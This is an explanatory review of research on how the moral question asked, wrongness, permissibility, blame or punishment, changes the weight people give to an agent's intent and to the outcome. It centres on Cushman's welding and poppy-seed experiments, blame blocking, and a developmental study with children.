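# How the Question Asked Changes the Weight of Intent and Outcome in Moral Judgment

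## Four moral questions and the two facts they draw on

When people judge a harmful act, they draw mainly on two facts, what the agent had in mind and what happened. How much each fact counts depends partly on which moral question they are answering. Fiery Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) introduces the problem with two drunk drivers. Hal and Peter drink beer at a bar, drive away drunk, and lose control of their cars on slick roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, by the paper's figures, Hal can expect a $250 fine for driving under the influence, and Peter faces two and a half to 15 years in prison for vehicular manslaughter.

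It is hard to argue that Peter behaved worse than Hal, since they did the same thing in the same condition and differed only in that Peter had a child in his way. Yet few people would want to give them the same penalty, because $250 is too little for killing a girl and years in prison are too much for damaging a tree. Cushman suggested that these two reactions answer different questions. People judge how wrong it was to drive home by the driver's state of mind, which was the same in both cases, but they also consider the harm when deciding what punishment each man deserves. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field published almost two decades later, still describes adult judgment in roughly these terms.

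### Intent and outcome

Intent here means the agent's mental state when acting, which consists of belief (expecting harm) and desire (wanting harm). Outcome means whether harm occurred.

The drivers share a mental state and differ in outcome. In a hunting example from Young and Saxe (2011), the mental states differ but the injury may be identical. People generally forgive a hunter who fires at a bird and hits a companion by mistake, and the legal penalties are minimal. They condemn a hunter who aims at the companion.

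In a simpler case, both facts vary. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, told children between four and eight about a ball, the box where the ball belongs, and Mom's mirror. Jack throws the ball at the box but hits the mirror and breaks it. This is accidental harm, because Jack caused damage he neither expected nor wanted. Cliff throws the ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. This is attempted harm, because Cliff meant to cause harm but caused none. With the two cases in which the ball goes where it was aimed, there are four combinations.

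| | The mirror breaks | The mirror survives |
|---|---|---|
| **The child aims at the mirror** | Intentional harm | Attempted harm (Cliff) |
| **The child aims at the box** | Accidental harm (Jack) | Benign act |

Researchers can learn little about how people weigh intent and outcome from intentional harm and the benign act, because in each case both facts support the same verdict. Jack and Cliff are more useful, because someone who cared only about outcomes would condemn Jack but not Cliff, and someone who cared only about intent would do the reverse.

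Belief and desire usually occur together, as they do in Cliff's case, but a person can have one without the other. Cushman gives the example of a host serving cake. If the host believes that the cake is poisoned, serving it is wrong even if the host wishes the guest no harm. Cushman's intuition is that serving it is not wrong if the host merely hopes that it is poisoned and does not believe that it is.

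Cushman's stories stated the agent's beliefs and desires separately because the word "intentional" can be unclear. A standard definition in philosophy counts a result as intentional when the agent both foresaw it and wanted it, and a rival account adds that the result must come about by the means the agent planned. Ordinary speakers do not reliably follow either definition. In experiments that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, people called a side effect intentional when it harmed the environment and unintentional when it helped. If moral judgment can affect whether people call a result intentional, a story that merely describes a harm as intentional leaves unclear what its readers are responding to. Cushman (2015) later made a more general argument in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, that the everyday idea of intentional harm combines mental states, an action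 and its consequences, and that moral judgment responds to all of them.

Hal and Peter do not fit the table perfectly. Neither expected or wanted a crash, so the girl's death counts as accidental harm, but driving drunk is much more culpable than missing a box with a ball. Recklessness and negligence lie between intending harm and being blameless for it. Recklessness means acting without due care when harm is easy to foresee, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Both are faults in the agent, not in the result. But a bad result can make an agent look more careless, and much of the later argument over Cushman's findings is about that possibility.

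### The four questions

Questions about wrongness and permissibility both concern the act. Cushman asked some respondents how wrong the agent's behaviour was, on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Others rated the behaviour on a scale from "permissible" to "forbidden", which is closer to asking whether a rule allows it. The two can differ in everyday use. Parking on a yellow line, for example, is forbidden, but few people would call it very wrong.

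Blame and punishment concern the person. *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* (Shultz, 1990) defines blaming someone as deciding that the person is at fault. Settling on a punishment means deciding what should happen to the person as a result. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved and how much punishment the agent should get, again on seven-point scales.

People distinguish between judging an act and judging the person who did it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which respondents compared two chief executives, one who asked for a cash bonus and one who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness. Respondents thought neither request was wrong, but they thought worse of the character of the executive who wanted the table.

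To compare the questions, one needs a measure of how far the result moves each answer. The outcome effect is the difference in rating between a harmful and a harmless ending when the agent's mental state is the same:

outcome effect = rating with harm − rating without harm

In a made-up example, people rate Peter's blame at 6 out of 7 and Hal's at 4, so the outcome effect for blame is 2 points. The same people rate the wrongness of both men's driving at 5, so the outcome effect for wrongness is zero. Cushman set out to find this kind of split, in which the outcome effect is larger for some moral questions than for others.

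The size of an outcome effect also depends on whether each respondent sees one version of a case or both. In a between-subjects design, one group reads about Hal, another reads about Peter, and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, each respondent reads about both drivers. This design needs fewer people, but respondents can see that the stories differ only in what stood in the car's path, and can decide on principle whether that should matter.

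People seem to answer differently when they can compare the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025), the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that respondents who compared paired cases tended to call both agents equally blameworthy. When each respondent saw only one case, those who read the more harmful ending gave more blame. The size of an outcome effect can therefore depend on whether each respondent sees one case or both, even when the stories are the same. Cushman asked different people the wrongness and blame questions, and although every respondent read eight stories, no one read the same story with two endings.

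### Moral luck

The urge to judge Peter more harshly conflicts with a principle that most people accept as soon as they hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it was within their control. Two people should therefore not be judged differently if the only other differences between them were outside their control. Peter had no control over whether a girl was playing where the car left the road, so by this principle he and Hal deserve the same judgment. Judging them differently because of results that neither controlled is a case of moral luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished several kinds of luck that affect moral judgment, and luck in how things turn out is called resultant luck.

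Adam Smith held that praise and blame properly belong to the intention, but observed that hardly anyone judges that way once a particular case is in view. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) doubts that the shock of a bad result is enough to explain this. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. The verdict depends on the result, but the person can work out both possible verdicts before learning what happened.

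Nagel also rejects the other remedy, giving up the principle. He argues that the drivers do not refute it as they would a rough generalisation, because each time we find another way in which a person lacked control, that lack seems relevant to us in its own right. He offers no solution, and reports that judgments an argument has shown to be irrational come back "as soon as the argument is over".

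Other philosophers have proposed solutions, and two of them matter for the psychology. The first, from Michael Zimmerman, distinguishes between how much a person is responsible for and how responsible the person is. Peter is responsible for more than Hal because he answers for a death and Hal for a tree, but Peter need not be more blameworthy. The second treats results as evidence of a person's state of mind. We seldom know exactly what someone intended or how committed they were, and a completed murder is some sign that the murderer was serious. On this view, we judge one person more harshly because we are unsure what each was thinking, and the difference would disappear if we knew that their states of mind were the same. This is partly a claim about how people reason, which experiments can test.

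The law has not settled the matter either. American criminal law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even when, as in Nagel's example, the victim survived because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. But the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same penalty for attempting at least some offences as for completing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the Control Principle might hold for some kinds of moral assessment but not others. If ordinary people reason that way, they could judge Hal's and Peter's driving equally wrong and want different punishments without contradicting themselves.

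### Two research traditions

Psychologists had been studying both kinds of judgment for decades, mostly in separate literatures, and had arrived at incompatible accounts of what adults do.

One line of research began with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who in 1932 described how children judge ink stains. Young children thought it worse to make a large stain by accident than a very small one on purpose; older children thought the opposite. Piaget, and later the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, argued that children start by judging actions by their results and later judge them by intentions instead. The change is less complete than they believed. As Cushman and colleagues recount, three-year-olds show some sensitivity to intent when the stories are carefully controlled, and adults never entirely stop caring about results. But the general direction of the change is not in doubt.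 Researchers in this tradition concluded that intent dominates in adults, and that a harmful intention is enough for condemnation even if no harm follows, so Cliff has done something bad even though the mirror is intact.

The other literature, attribution theory, studies how people explain events and assign responsibility for them. It goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider. As Alicke (2000) summarises it, Heider's 1958 account set out levels of responsibility, from mere association with an event, through committing the act, to foreseeing and finally intending the result. Later theorists turned this into a sequence of decisions. In Shultz's version, the judge first asks whether the accused caused the harm. If so, the judge asks whether the accused is responsible for it or has an excuse, then whether a justification removes the blame, and only then how much to punish. Each step presupposes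 the one before, so the judge clears Cliff at the first step because he did not cause the harm.

Shultz wrote this sequence into a computer program and ran it on real disputes. Its judgments of blame matched the courts' decisions in 84 per cent of 95 English and American cases, and the recorded decisions in 97 per cent of 58 cases that anthropologists had collected in societies without writing. That is a good record for a short list of rules. But Shultz drew both collections from cases of actual harm-doing, where the first step seldom rules anyone out, so they are a poor test of the claim that separates the two traditions, which concerns people who try to do harm and fail.

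The premise that responsibility requires causation has lasted. Rose, Hou and colleagues start from it in *Cause and fault in development* and trace it through philosophy, law and psychology. They point out that even theorists who think a wish to blame distorts people's causal judgments assume that some causal link is in place first.

Cushman noticed that researchers in the two traditions had been asking different questions. Piaget's successors tended to ask whether someone had behaved badly, wrongly or naughtily, though some also asked about punishment. Attribution theorists usually asked how much blame, responsibility or punishment the person deserved. The two groups also used different stories and often studied people of different ages. Any of these differences might have produced the disagreement.

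This could be tested by keeping the stories the same and changing only the question. If judgments of wrongness then depended mainly on intent, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on outcomes, the two traditions would have described different judgments rather than given rival accounts of the same one. That result would also cast doubt on the common-sense assumption that an act deserves punishment if and only if it was wrong.

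## How much intent and outcome move each answer

Cushman ran this test with volunteers on a Harvard website, the Moral Sense Test. In the first experiment, one group judged wrongness and another judged blame. In the second, two new groups read the same stories, and one judged permissibility while the other judged punishment. Each of the four groups had 160 people.

### Jenny and the welding class

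In one story, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld pieces of metal together with a partner. Cushman varied her desire, her belief and the outcome (which Cushman calls the "consequence") to make eight versions of the story. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or wants only to weld the metal. She either believes that heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner, who is holding it, or believes that the weld will injure no one. When she welds, either the metal burns her partner's hand or the partner happens to let go and escapes unhurt.

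In four of the versions, Jenny either expects and wants the burn or does neither, as in the example of the ball and the mirror. In the other four, she has only the belief or only the desire. She may expect the burn without wanting it, and weld anyway, or hope for a burn that she thinks will not happen. Most studies leave such cases out, and Cushman criticised this omission in 2015.

Seven more settings, including a carnival and a dentist's office, had the same eight variations, for a total of 64 scenarios. The harms included a broken ankle, a punch on the nose and a poisoning. Each respondent read eight scenarios in random order, one from each setting, and saw each combination of belief, desire and outcome once. Cushman excluded respondents who finished a question in under four seconds or gave plainly false personal details, such as an age of five and a postgraduate degree.

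With Jenny's name filled in, the four questions read as follows.

| Judgment | Wording | Labels on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | "How wrong was Jenny's behavior?" | 1 "Not at all", 4 "Somewhat", 7 "Very much" |
| Permissibility | "Jenny's behavior was:" | 1 "Permissible", 7 "Forbidden" |
| Blame | "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" | 1 "None at all", 4 "Some", 7 "Very much" |
| Punishment | "How much should Jenny be punished?" | 1 "None at all", 4 "Some", 7 "Very much" |

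### From ratings to shares

For each question, 160 people rated eight scenarios each, giving 1,280 ratings, or about 20 per scenario. Cushman averaged the ratings for each scenario, then calculated how much of the variation among the eight versions of a story came from belief, desire and outcome. The calculation excluded differences between stories, so the results did not depend on whether people thought poisoning was worse than punching.

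The calculation uses sums of squares. To get the total, take each version's average rating, subtract the mean of all eight, square the result, and add up the squares. To get the sum of squares for belief, do the same thing after replacing each rating with the mean of the four versions that share its value for belief. Then:

share due to belief = sum of squares for belief ÷ total sum of squares

Statisticians call this proportion eta squared, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*.

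Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings of Jenny start at 1, and that belief adds 3 points, desire adds 2 and a burned hand adds 1. The eight versions then score 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 28. The four versions in which Jenny expects the burn average 5.5 and the other four average 2.5. Both averages are 1.5 points from the mean, so the sum of squares for belief is 8 × 1.5², or 18. The same calculation gives 8 for desire and 2 for outcome. Dividing each by 28 shows that belief accounts for 64% of the variation, desire for 29% and outcome for 7%.

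Because of the squaring, shares make small effects look smaller than they are. In the example, belief moves the rating three times as far as outcome does, yet its share is nine times as large. The square root of the ratio between two shares shows how far one fact moved the ratings compared with the other.

### What moved each judgment

The table gives Cushman's shares. The last column, calculated from their square roots, compares how far outcome and belief each moved the ratings.

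| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome | Outcome effect ÷ belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% | 0.22 |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% | 0.22 |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% | 0.66 |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% | 0.73 |

Whether Jenny's partner got burned made little difference to how wrong people thought her behaviour was, but it mattered far more to how much blame or punishment they thought she deserved. The paper's sentence comparing 22% with 3% attributes both figures to blame, but the 3% is for wrongness.

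The second experiment partly tested whether wrongness and blame represented wider classes of judgment. The figures for wrongness and permissibility were nearly identical, which suggests that at least these two belong together. The experiment also addressed whether respondents who blamed Jenny for the burn might have meant only that she caused it, as people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. Punishment has no such purely causal sense, and outcome counted for about as much under punishment as under blame, which suggests that respondents were not using blame only to mean cause.

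Outcome did have some effect on wrongness, and it was statistically significant (p = .025). If outcome made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up by chance in about one in 40 such studies. The effect on permissibility was clearer (p = .004). Kupfer and colleagues therefore overstate the result a little when they write that wrongness depended on belief and desire "regardless of the harm's actual occurrence or magnitude". They also describe Cushman as comparing severe harm with minor harm, but these two experiments compared harm with no harm, so the results don't show how each judgment changes as an injury gets worse.

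Next to the outcome effect on wrongness, the paper also prints a much larger number, .54. This is partial eta squared, for which Lakens gives the formula:

partial eta squared = sum of squares for the effect ÷ (sum of squares for the effect + sum of squares for error)

Partial eta squared leaves belief and desire out of the denominator, so it compares the outcome effect only with how much that effect varies across the eight settings. A small effect that appears in nearly every setting will therefore score high. The .54 and the 3% are both correct, but only the 3% compares outcome with belief and desire. A second formula in Lakens calculates partial eta squared from the reported test statistics. For blame, the statistics for belief and desire imply .91 and .71, but the paper reports .95 and .88, so there is a misprint somewhere.

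Belief outweighed desire under all four questions. People thought it worse for Jenny to weld when she expected to burn her partner but did not want to than when she wanted to but did not expect it. The size of the gap varied, however. By the same square-root calculation, desire moved wrongness a little under 60% as far as belief did, blame about half as far, and punishment almost 90% as far. Cushman took the second experiment as support for the common view that punishment follows from blame. Outcome does affect the two similarly, but this view does not explain why desire counts for more, relative to belief, in punishment than in blame. Some respondents may also have inferred one mental state from the other, for example by assuming that Jenny wanted to burn her partner because she expected to, even when the story ruled that out.

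Intent still outweighed outcome under every question. The shares imply that adding both belief and desire moves blame more than twice as much as changing the outcome does. The ratio is about two and a half for punishment and about seven for wrongness and permissibility. So on average, the Jenny who tries to burn her partner and fails gets more blame and punishment than the Jenny who burns her partner by accident. The two drunk drivers differed only in outcome, so the gap between their penalties doesn't show whether outcome matters more than intent.

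### The difference between two outcome effects

A larger share for outcome does not by itself establish the split, because outcome's share also rises when belief has a smaller effect. If belief added 1 point instead of 3 in the invented ratings, the total sum of squares would fall from 28 to 12 and outcome's share would rise from 7% to 17%, although a burned hand would still add exactly 1 point. Lakens warns that shares are hard to compare between studies because the total changes with the design, and the same problem arises when comparing groups who answer different questions. Belief had a smaller share under blame than under wrongness, so this could explain part of the rise in outcome's share.

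What measures the split directly is the question-by-outcome interaction, which is the outcome effect under one question minus the outcome effect under another. For blame and wrongness:

interaction = (blame with harm − blame without harm) − (wrongness with harm − wrongness without harm)

The interaction is a difference between two differences. With the invented ratings for the two drunk drivers, it is (6 − 4) − (5 − 5), or 2 points. If people rated blame higher than wrongness by the same amount in every case, the extra would cancel out and the interaction would still be 2. An interaction of zero means that the outcome affects both judgments equally, whether by a lot, a little, or not at all.

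Cushman first tested the interaction across all the stories and found that outcome affected blame more than wrongness (F = 16.20, p = .005). F here is large when the interaction is large relative to how much it varied from one setting to another. Overall severity did not differ significantly between the two questions.

In the next tests, Cushman kept what the agent wanted and expected the same, and compared stories where harm happened with stories where it did not. One test covered attempted harm, where the agent wanted and expected harm, and the other covered accidental harm, where the agent neither wanted nor expected it.

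| Comparison | Attempted harm | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blame against wrongness | F = 10.44, p = .014 | F = 7.95, p = .026 |
| Punishment against wrongness | F = 20.61, p = .003 | F = 6.01, p = .044 |

Luck changes Jenny's blame and punishment more than it changes the wrongness of what she did. Good luck lowers them when she is malicious but her partner lets go in time, and bad luck raises them when she is innocent but burns her partner. Blame and wrongness ratings differed most in the stories of attempted harm, where people judged the act quite wrong but somewhat less deserving of blame.

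All four results are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because each test uses wrongness ratings from the same 160 people. The evidence is weaker for accidental harm, and the result for punishment only just passes the conventional .05 threshold. Cushman reported no matching test for permissibility, which is grouped with wrongness because their shares are similar.

Other researchers have since replicated the difference between punishment and wrongness. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports two replications, one within-subjects, and in both the gap between harmful and neutral outcomes was larger for punishment than for wrongness (p < .001). The evidence for a difference between blame and wrongness is less consistent. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) had the same people make both judgments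 about a larger set of scenarios and found no significant difference in the effect of outcome.

### What the averages leave out

Cushman's percentages describe variation among scenario averages. The 62% share for belief would probably be a good deal lower for individual answers, because averaging some 20 ratings cancels out much of the disagreement between the people who gave them. Cushman repeated the comparisons between questions using single responses instead of averages, and the same differences were significant, so averaging probably didn't create them.

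It remains unclear how many people the result describes. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, object that psychologists often report what "participants" judged without checking how many of them did so. An average outcome effect of one point might mean that everyone moved by a point, or that one person in six went from the bottom of the scale to the top while the rest did not move. Cushman's design cannot show whether any one person weighs intent and outcome differently when the question changes, because no respondent judged both how wrong Jenny was and what she deserved.

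The shares also depend on how far apart the versions of the stories were. OnlineStatBook's *Proportion of Variance Explained* illustrates this with experiments on alcohol and driving. Alcohol will explain more of the variation in driving if the doses cover a wider range, and less if the drivers are more varied, even if alcohol works in the same way each time. Cushman varied belief about as widely as possible, from expecting an injury to being confident of none, but the outcomes ranged only from no harm to injuries like a burned hand. If Jenny's partner had died, outcome would probably have explained a larger share, perhaps under every question. The 62% and 3% therefore don't show how much belief matters relative to outcome in general. The comparison between questions is more reliable, because all four groups read the same stories.

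Another problem with measuring the interaction in scale points is that a point of blame may not equal a point of wrongness. If people spread their answers more widely when rating blame, every difference on the blame scale would grow, including the effect of outcome. An interaction would then appear even if people gave intent and outcome the same relative weight in both judgments. Cushman later listed the scales' vague labels among the method's weaknesses, along with giving each person several stories in a row.

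Stretching a scale doesn't change the shares, because it enlarges all the sums of squares in proportion. But outcome's share also rises when belief matters less, as already described. In Cushman's data, the shares and the interactions agree. A stretched scale alone would have left outcome's share at 3%, and a weaker effect of belief alone would have left the interaction at zero, so neither can explain the results by itself.

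### Blame without harm

One part of the results surprised Cushman. Attribution theorists proposed that people consider causation first when they assign blame. If so, Jenny's beliefs and desires should matter a great deal when her partner gets burned and hardly at all when the partner lets go. A malicious Jenny whose plan fails should then be rated near 1, as should a Jenny who neither intends nor causes harm.

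In an analysis of variance, this would show up as a large interaction between mental state and outcome within the blame ratings. This is separate from the question-by-outcome interaction, which compares ratings under two questions. Cushman found two significant interactions among belief, desire and outcome for blame, but each accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation, and found none for punishment. The effects were mostly additive, as they are in the invented ratings above. Malice raised Jenny's blame by about the same amount whether her partner escaped or got hurt.

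Neither harm nor intent is a precondition of blame. Cushman's respondents blamed the malicious Jenny though she hurt nobody, whereas Shultz's computer program would have cleared her at its first step. Respondents also gave slightly more blame to a Jenny who burned her partner in complete innocence than to one whose innocent welding hurt nobody, and the increase was larger for blame than for wrongness.

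Outcome affected the ratings so much that attribution theorists were almost certainly right that causing harm matters to blame. Cushman suspected that the harmless endings were the problem, because people with no injury to explain had no cause to look for and judged Jenny's state of mind instead. Experiments 3 and 4 tested that idea with stories in which the victim was harmed in some other way.

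## The two-process explanation and its tests

Cushman explained the split by proposing that people judge harmful acts through two separate processes. In the causal process, they start from a harm and look for its cause. In the mental-state process, they start from an act and examine the mental state of the person who acted. How much they rely on each process depends on the moral question they are asked.

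### How the model works

The causal process begins when something bad has happened. People look for whoever caused it and condemn that person, whatever he or she intended. They clear anyone who turns out not to have caused it. If nothing bad has happened, there is no cause to look for, and the process produces no verdict.

The mental-state process begins with a person's action. People ask whether the person expected to cause harm and, to a lesser extent, whether the person wanted to. If so, they condemn the act, even if no one was hurt or something else caused the harm.

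People rely almost entirely on the mental-state process when they judge whether an act is wrong or permissible. When they assign blame or punishment, they use both processes, which can conflict. The table applies the model to Jenny, the welder in Cushman's stories.

| What happens | Verdict from the causal process | Verdict from the mental-state process |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny burns her partner on purpose | Against Jenny | Against Jenny |
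| Jenny burns her partner by accident | Against Jenny | For Jenny |
| Jenny tries to burn her partner, who escapes unhurt | None | Against Jenny |
| Jenny tries and fails, but something else burns her partner | For Jenny | Against Jenny |

The two-process model accounts for the surprising results on blame in Cushman's first two experiments. An innocent Jenny who burns her partner gets some blame because she caused the burn. A malicious Jenny whose partner lets go in time causes no harm, but this doesn't count in her favour, so her malice counts in full. Cushman and colleagues suggest that the model also explains why philosophers find moral luck so hard to resolve, because people reach two answers to the same problem and luck affects only one of them.

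Intent also matters a good deal to punishment. Cushman thinks this is partly because people explicitly believe that only wrong acts deserve punishment, so their view of Jenny's state of mind limits how much they would punish her for causing a burn. Cushman gave no formula for how the verdicts compete, so the model predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

Most earlier theories, including attribution theory, describe a single process in which people combine cause and intent before reaching any moral verdict. Cushman agrees that, on any theory, people must work out causes and mental states separately. The dispute is over whether each leads to its own moral verdict before the two are combined.

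In a strict single-process account, blame requires both causing harm and having a guilty mind, and Cushman's first two experiments had already counted against that. In a looser one, people add up belief, desire and outcome, and give outcome more weight when judging blame than when judging wrongness. This would fit the first two experiments as well as the two-process model does. To separate the accounts, Cushman needed a case in which both single-process accounts make the wrong prediction.

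### When something else causes the harm

Cushman found such a case by rewriting the harmless endings. In Experiment 3, Jenny's partner still lets go of the metal in time, but then burns a hand on a different piece of hot metal. The partner therefore gets burned in all eight versions, and the versions differ in whether Jenny caused the burn. Three new groups of 160 people rated wrongness, blame or punishment.

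In the cases where Jenny tries to harm her partner and fails, the partner either walks away unhurt or is burned by touching the other piece of metal. Jenny has the same intent in both cases and causes no harm in either. People who require causation before blaming should therefore clear her in both, and people who add up points for intent and harm caused should give her the same score in both. On the two-process model, the burn gives people a harm to explain, and in explaining it they see that Jenny didn't cause it. They should then assign her less blame and punishment than when her partner is unhurt, but judge her act equally wrong.

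The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from each fact, with the figures from the first two experiments in brackets.

| Judgment | Whether Jenny caused the burn (outcome, in Experiments 1 and 2) | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 6% (3%) | 64% (62%) | 18% (21%) |
| Blame | 56% (22%) | 25% (50%) | 3% (13%) |
| Punishment | 36% (20%) | 36% (38%) | 10% (30%) |

Cause became the largest influence on blame and matched belief as an influence on punishment, but it barely affected wrongness. As before, comparing the ratings directly gives better evidence than comparing the shares. The half of the stories in which Jenny causes the burn were identical in the old and new experiments. If the new endings made people more lenient, ratings should have dropped more in the rewritten stories than in the identical ones. They did for blame (F = 37.08, p < .001) and punishment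 (F = 9.89, p = .016), but not detectably for wrongness (F = 1.54, p = .255).

Cushman describes the wrongness judgments as unchanged, which is slightly too strong. They were slightly but consistently lower in Experiment 3 (F = 76.20, p < .001). But the drop was about as large in the stories that had not changed, so it probably came from a difference between the groups of participants or from the other stories they read, rather than from the new endings.

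Belief also affected blame and punishment less when something else burned the partner, as the model predicts, but it still had an effect. If people had ignored Jenny's beliefs once they found another cause, the interaction between belief and cause would have explained as much of the variation in blame as belief did. The interaction explained 5%, while belief explained 25%. These shares imply that expecting a burn raised Jenny's blame almost 40% as much when she did not cause the burn as when she did. For punishment, the figure is a little under half.

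Cushman considered two other explanations. Another culprit in the story might have distracted people from the agent, or people might have divided a fixed amount of condemnation between the two. Cushman replied that either of these should have lowered wrongness ratings too. This is a good answer to the fixed-amount explanation but a less convincing one to distraction, because asking how wrong Jenny's behaviour was draws people's attention back to what she did, and asking how much blame she deserves may not.

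### The poppy seeds

Cushman called the effect blame blocking because finding a cause elsewhere seems to block people from considering a failed attacker's intent. In Experiment 4, Cushman tried to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier method by having each person read only one story and choose a prison sentence instead of a point on a vaguely labelled scale.

Brown and Smith are runners, and Brown wants Smith out of a championship race. Brown is certain, mistakenly, that Smith has a fatal allergy to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad while Smith is in the bathroom. In one version, Smith finishes the salad and is fine. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which Smith really is allergic, and Smith dies. (The printed story gives Brown the hazelnut allergy at one point, evidently by mistake.) Participants imagined they were jurors and rated how much prison time Brown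 deserved, on a nine-point scale from none to life.

Cushman first collected 200 responses to each version. Sentences were lower overall when Smith died, but not significantly (p = .11). Cushman then looked at the distribution of answers and found a clearer difference. When Smith died, 34.5% of people gave Brown no punishment, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed (p = .001). Because this pattern came from inspecting the data, Cushman checked it with another 100 people for each version. This time, 45% gave Brown no punishment when Smith died, compared with 16% when Smith was unharmed (p < .001).

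Among people who gave Brown any prison time, sentence length did not differ significantly between the versions in either sample. Cushman concluded that blame blocking is all or nothing. In his account, some people look for the cause of Smith's death, find the hazelnuts, and stop there. Others go on to consider what Brown was trying to do, and since that is the same in both versions, they give the same sentence. A mix of these two responses might also explain why belief kept part of its influence in Experiment 3.

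The evidence for equal sentences is weaker than the evidence for the extra acquittals. Cushman acknowledged that the evidence on sentences comes from one pair of stories and rests on failing to find a difference. The comparison also includes only people who punished Brown. Those who drop out of it when Smith dies may well be the more lenient ones, and the harsher remaining group could hide a small reduction in sentences. In any case, most people in both samples sent Brown to prison whether or not Smith died.

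### What the prison sentence is for

The question "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" doesn't specify the crime. If Smith is unharmed, the prison time can only be for sprinkling the poppy seeds. If Smith dies, some people may think the question is about the death. Brown did not cause the death, so "none" would be a sensible answer, and explaining it would not require competing processes.

Karolina Prochownik raised this possibility in 2017, after finding that people with a legal education tended to show blame blocking only when the question was vague. A follow-up with both lawyers and lay people did not reproduce that finding. Prochownik and Cushman then tested the explanation in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?* (2019).

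In their first experiment, 1,280 Americans recruited online each read one of 16 stories about a failed attempt to cause harm. Half the stories involved injury and half property damage. Some people got the original question, and others got a clearer one that told them to consider "the complete set of behaviors and facts". People gave milder sentences when the intended harm came about some other way (p < .001), and the clearer question did not reduce this effect. The effect was larger in some stories than in others, and the difference between injury and property damage did not explain why.

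Blame blocking is therefore not limited to the salad story. But the "complete set" of facts includes the coincidental harm, so people could still have sentenced the attacker for that harm alone. In a second experiment, Prochownik and Cushman returned to the story of the two runners. They asked people who read that Smith died to choose a sentence and then say what they had thought it was for. After removing people who misunderstood the story, the researchers had 420 responses to each version. Of the people who read about the death, 56% said the sentence was for the poppy seeds, 19% said it was for the death, and 24% said it was for both.

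| People counted in the version where Smith dies | No punishment when Smith dies | No punishment when Smith is unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 18% |
| Everyone except those who sentenced Brown for the death alone | 28% | 18% |
| Those who sentenced Brown for both | 43% | 18% |
| Those who sentenced Brown for the poppy seeds alone | 22% | 18% |

Excluding the people who were thinking only of the death shrinks the gap from 17 points to 10. The remaining gap is statistically significant (p = .001), but it comes mostly from people who had both the attempt and the death in mind. Among those who thought they were sentencing Brown for the poppy seeds alone, the gap is 4 points and could easily be due to chance (p = .20).

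Prochownik and Cushman point out that this fits the two-process model, since people can hardly look for the cause of a death they are not thinking about. It also fits a simpler idea from Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, who proposed in 2014 that people average a high level of blame for the attempt with a low level for the death. To check this, Prochownik and Cushman asked the people who answered for both events to give a separate sentence for the poppy seeds. If they had been averaging, that sentence should have been higher than the combined one. It was about the same, with a mean of 3.29 on the nine-point scale compared with 3.57 for both events together, and 40% of this group gave no punishment even for the poppy seeds alone.

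That is evidence against averaging, though people may have kept the later sentence close to the one they had already given. The order of the questions also creates a problem for the main result. Someone who had just let a would-be poisoner go free might have justified the decision by saying that the question was about the death, which would make misreading look more common than it was.

Different readings of the question probably explain much of blame blocking, but not all of it. Prochownik and Cushman name two other explanations that they did not test. People might judge Brown less harshly because Smith would have died anyway, or the extra details about the hazelnuts might distract them. If the first explanation is right, the single-process account could still hold if it included whether the attempt made any difference to the victim.

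### Naughtiness and punishment in children

In the two-process model, the causal process develops first, and the mental-state process later joins it without replacing it. Cushman and colleagues tested this with 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about accidental harm and one about attempted harm, such as those about Jack, Cliff and the mirror. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the character should be punished and whether the character was "a bad, naughty" boy or girl. The second question served as a child's version of the question about wrongness.

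To rule out any influence from earlier answers, the researchers looked at the first answer each child gave. After an accident, 53% of the children said the character should be punished, but only 34% called the character naughty. After a failed attempt, 56% said the character should be punished and 77% called the character naughty. Adults show the same pattern, but the four-year-olds did not. The gaps between the two questions, added together for accidents and failed attempts, rose from 26 percentage points at age five to 46 at age eight.

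Cushman and colleagues proposed that children first come to see naughtiness as a matter of intent, and that this idea then limits whom they are willing to punish. Children also get better with age at understanding other people's thoughts and controlling their first reactions. If those improvements fully explained the shift toward intent, judgments of naughtiness and punishment should change together.

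Older children were less likely to punish accidents, and in the first stories the children heard, judgments of naughtiness accounted for 75% of this link with age. Judgments about punishment accounted for only 28% of the link between age and judgments of naughtiness. This difference would be expected if ideas about naughtiness change first, but each child took part at only one age, so the data cannot show which judgment changed first in any individual. The same difference would also appear if the question about naughtiness were simply a more reliable measure of children's growing attention to intent.

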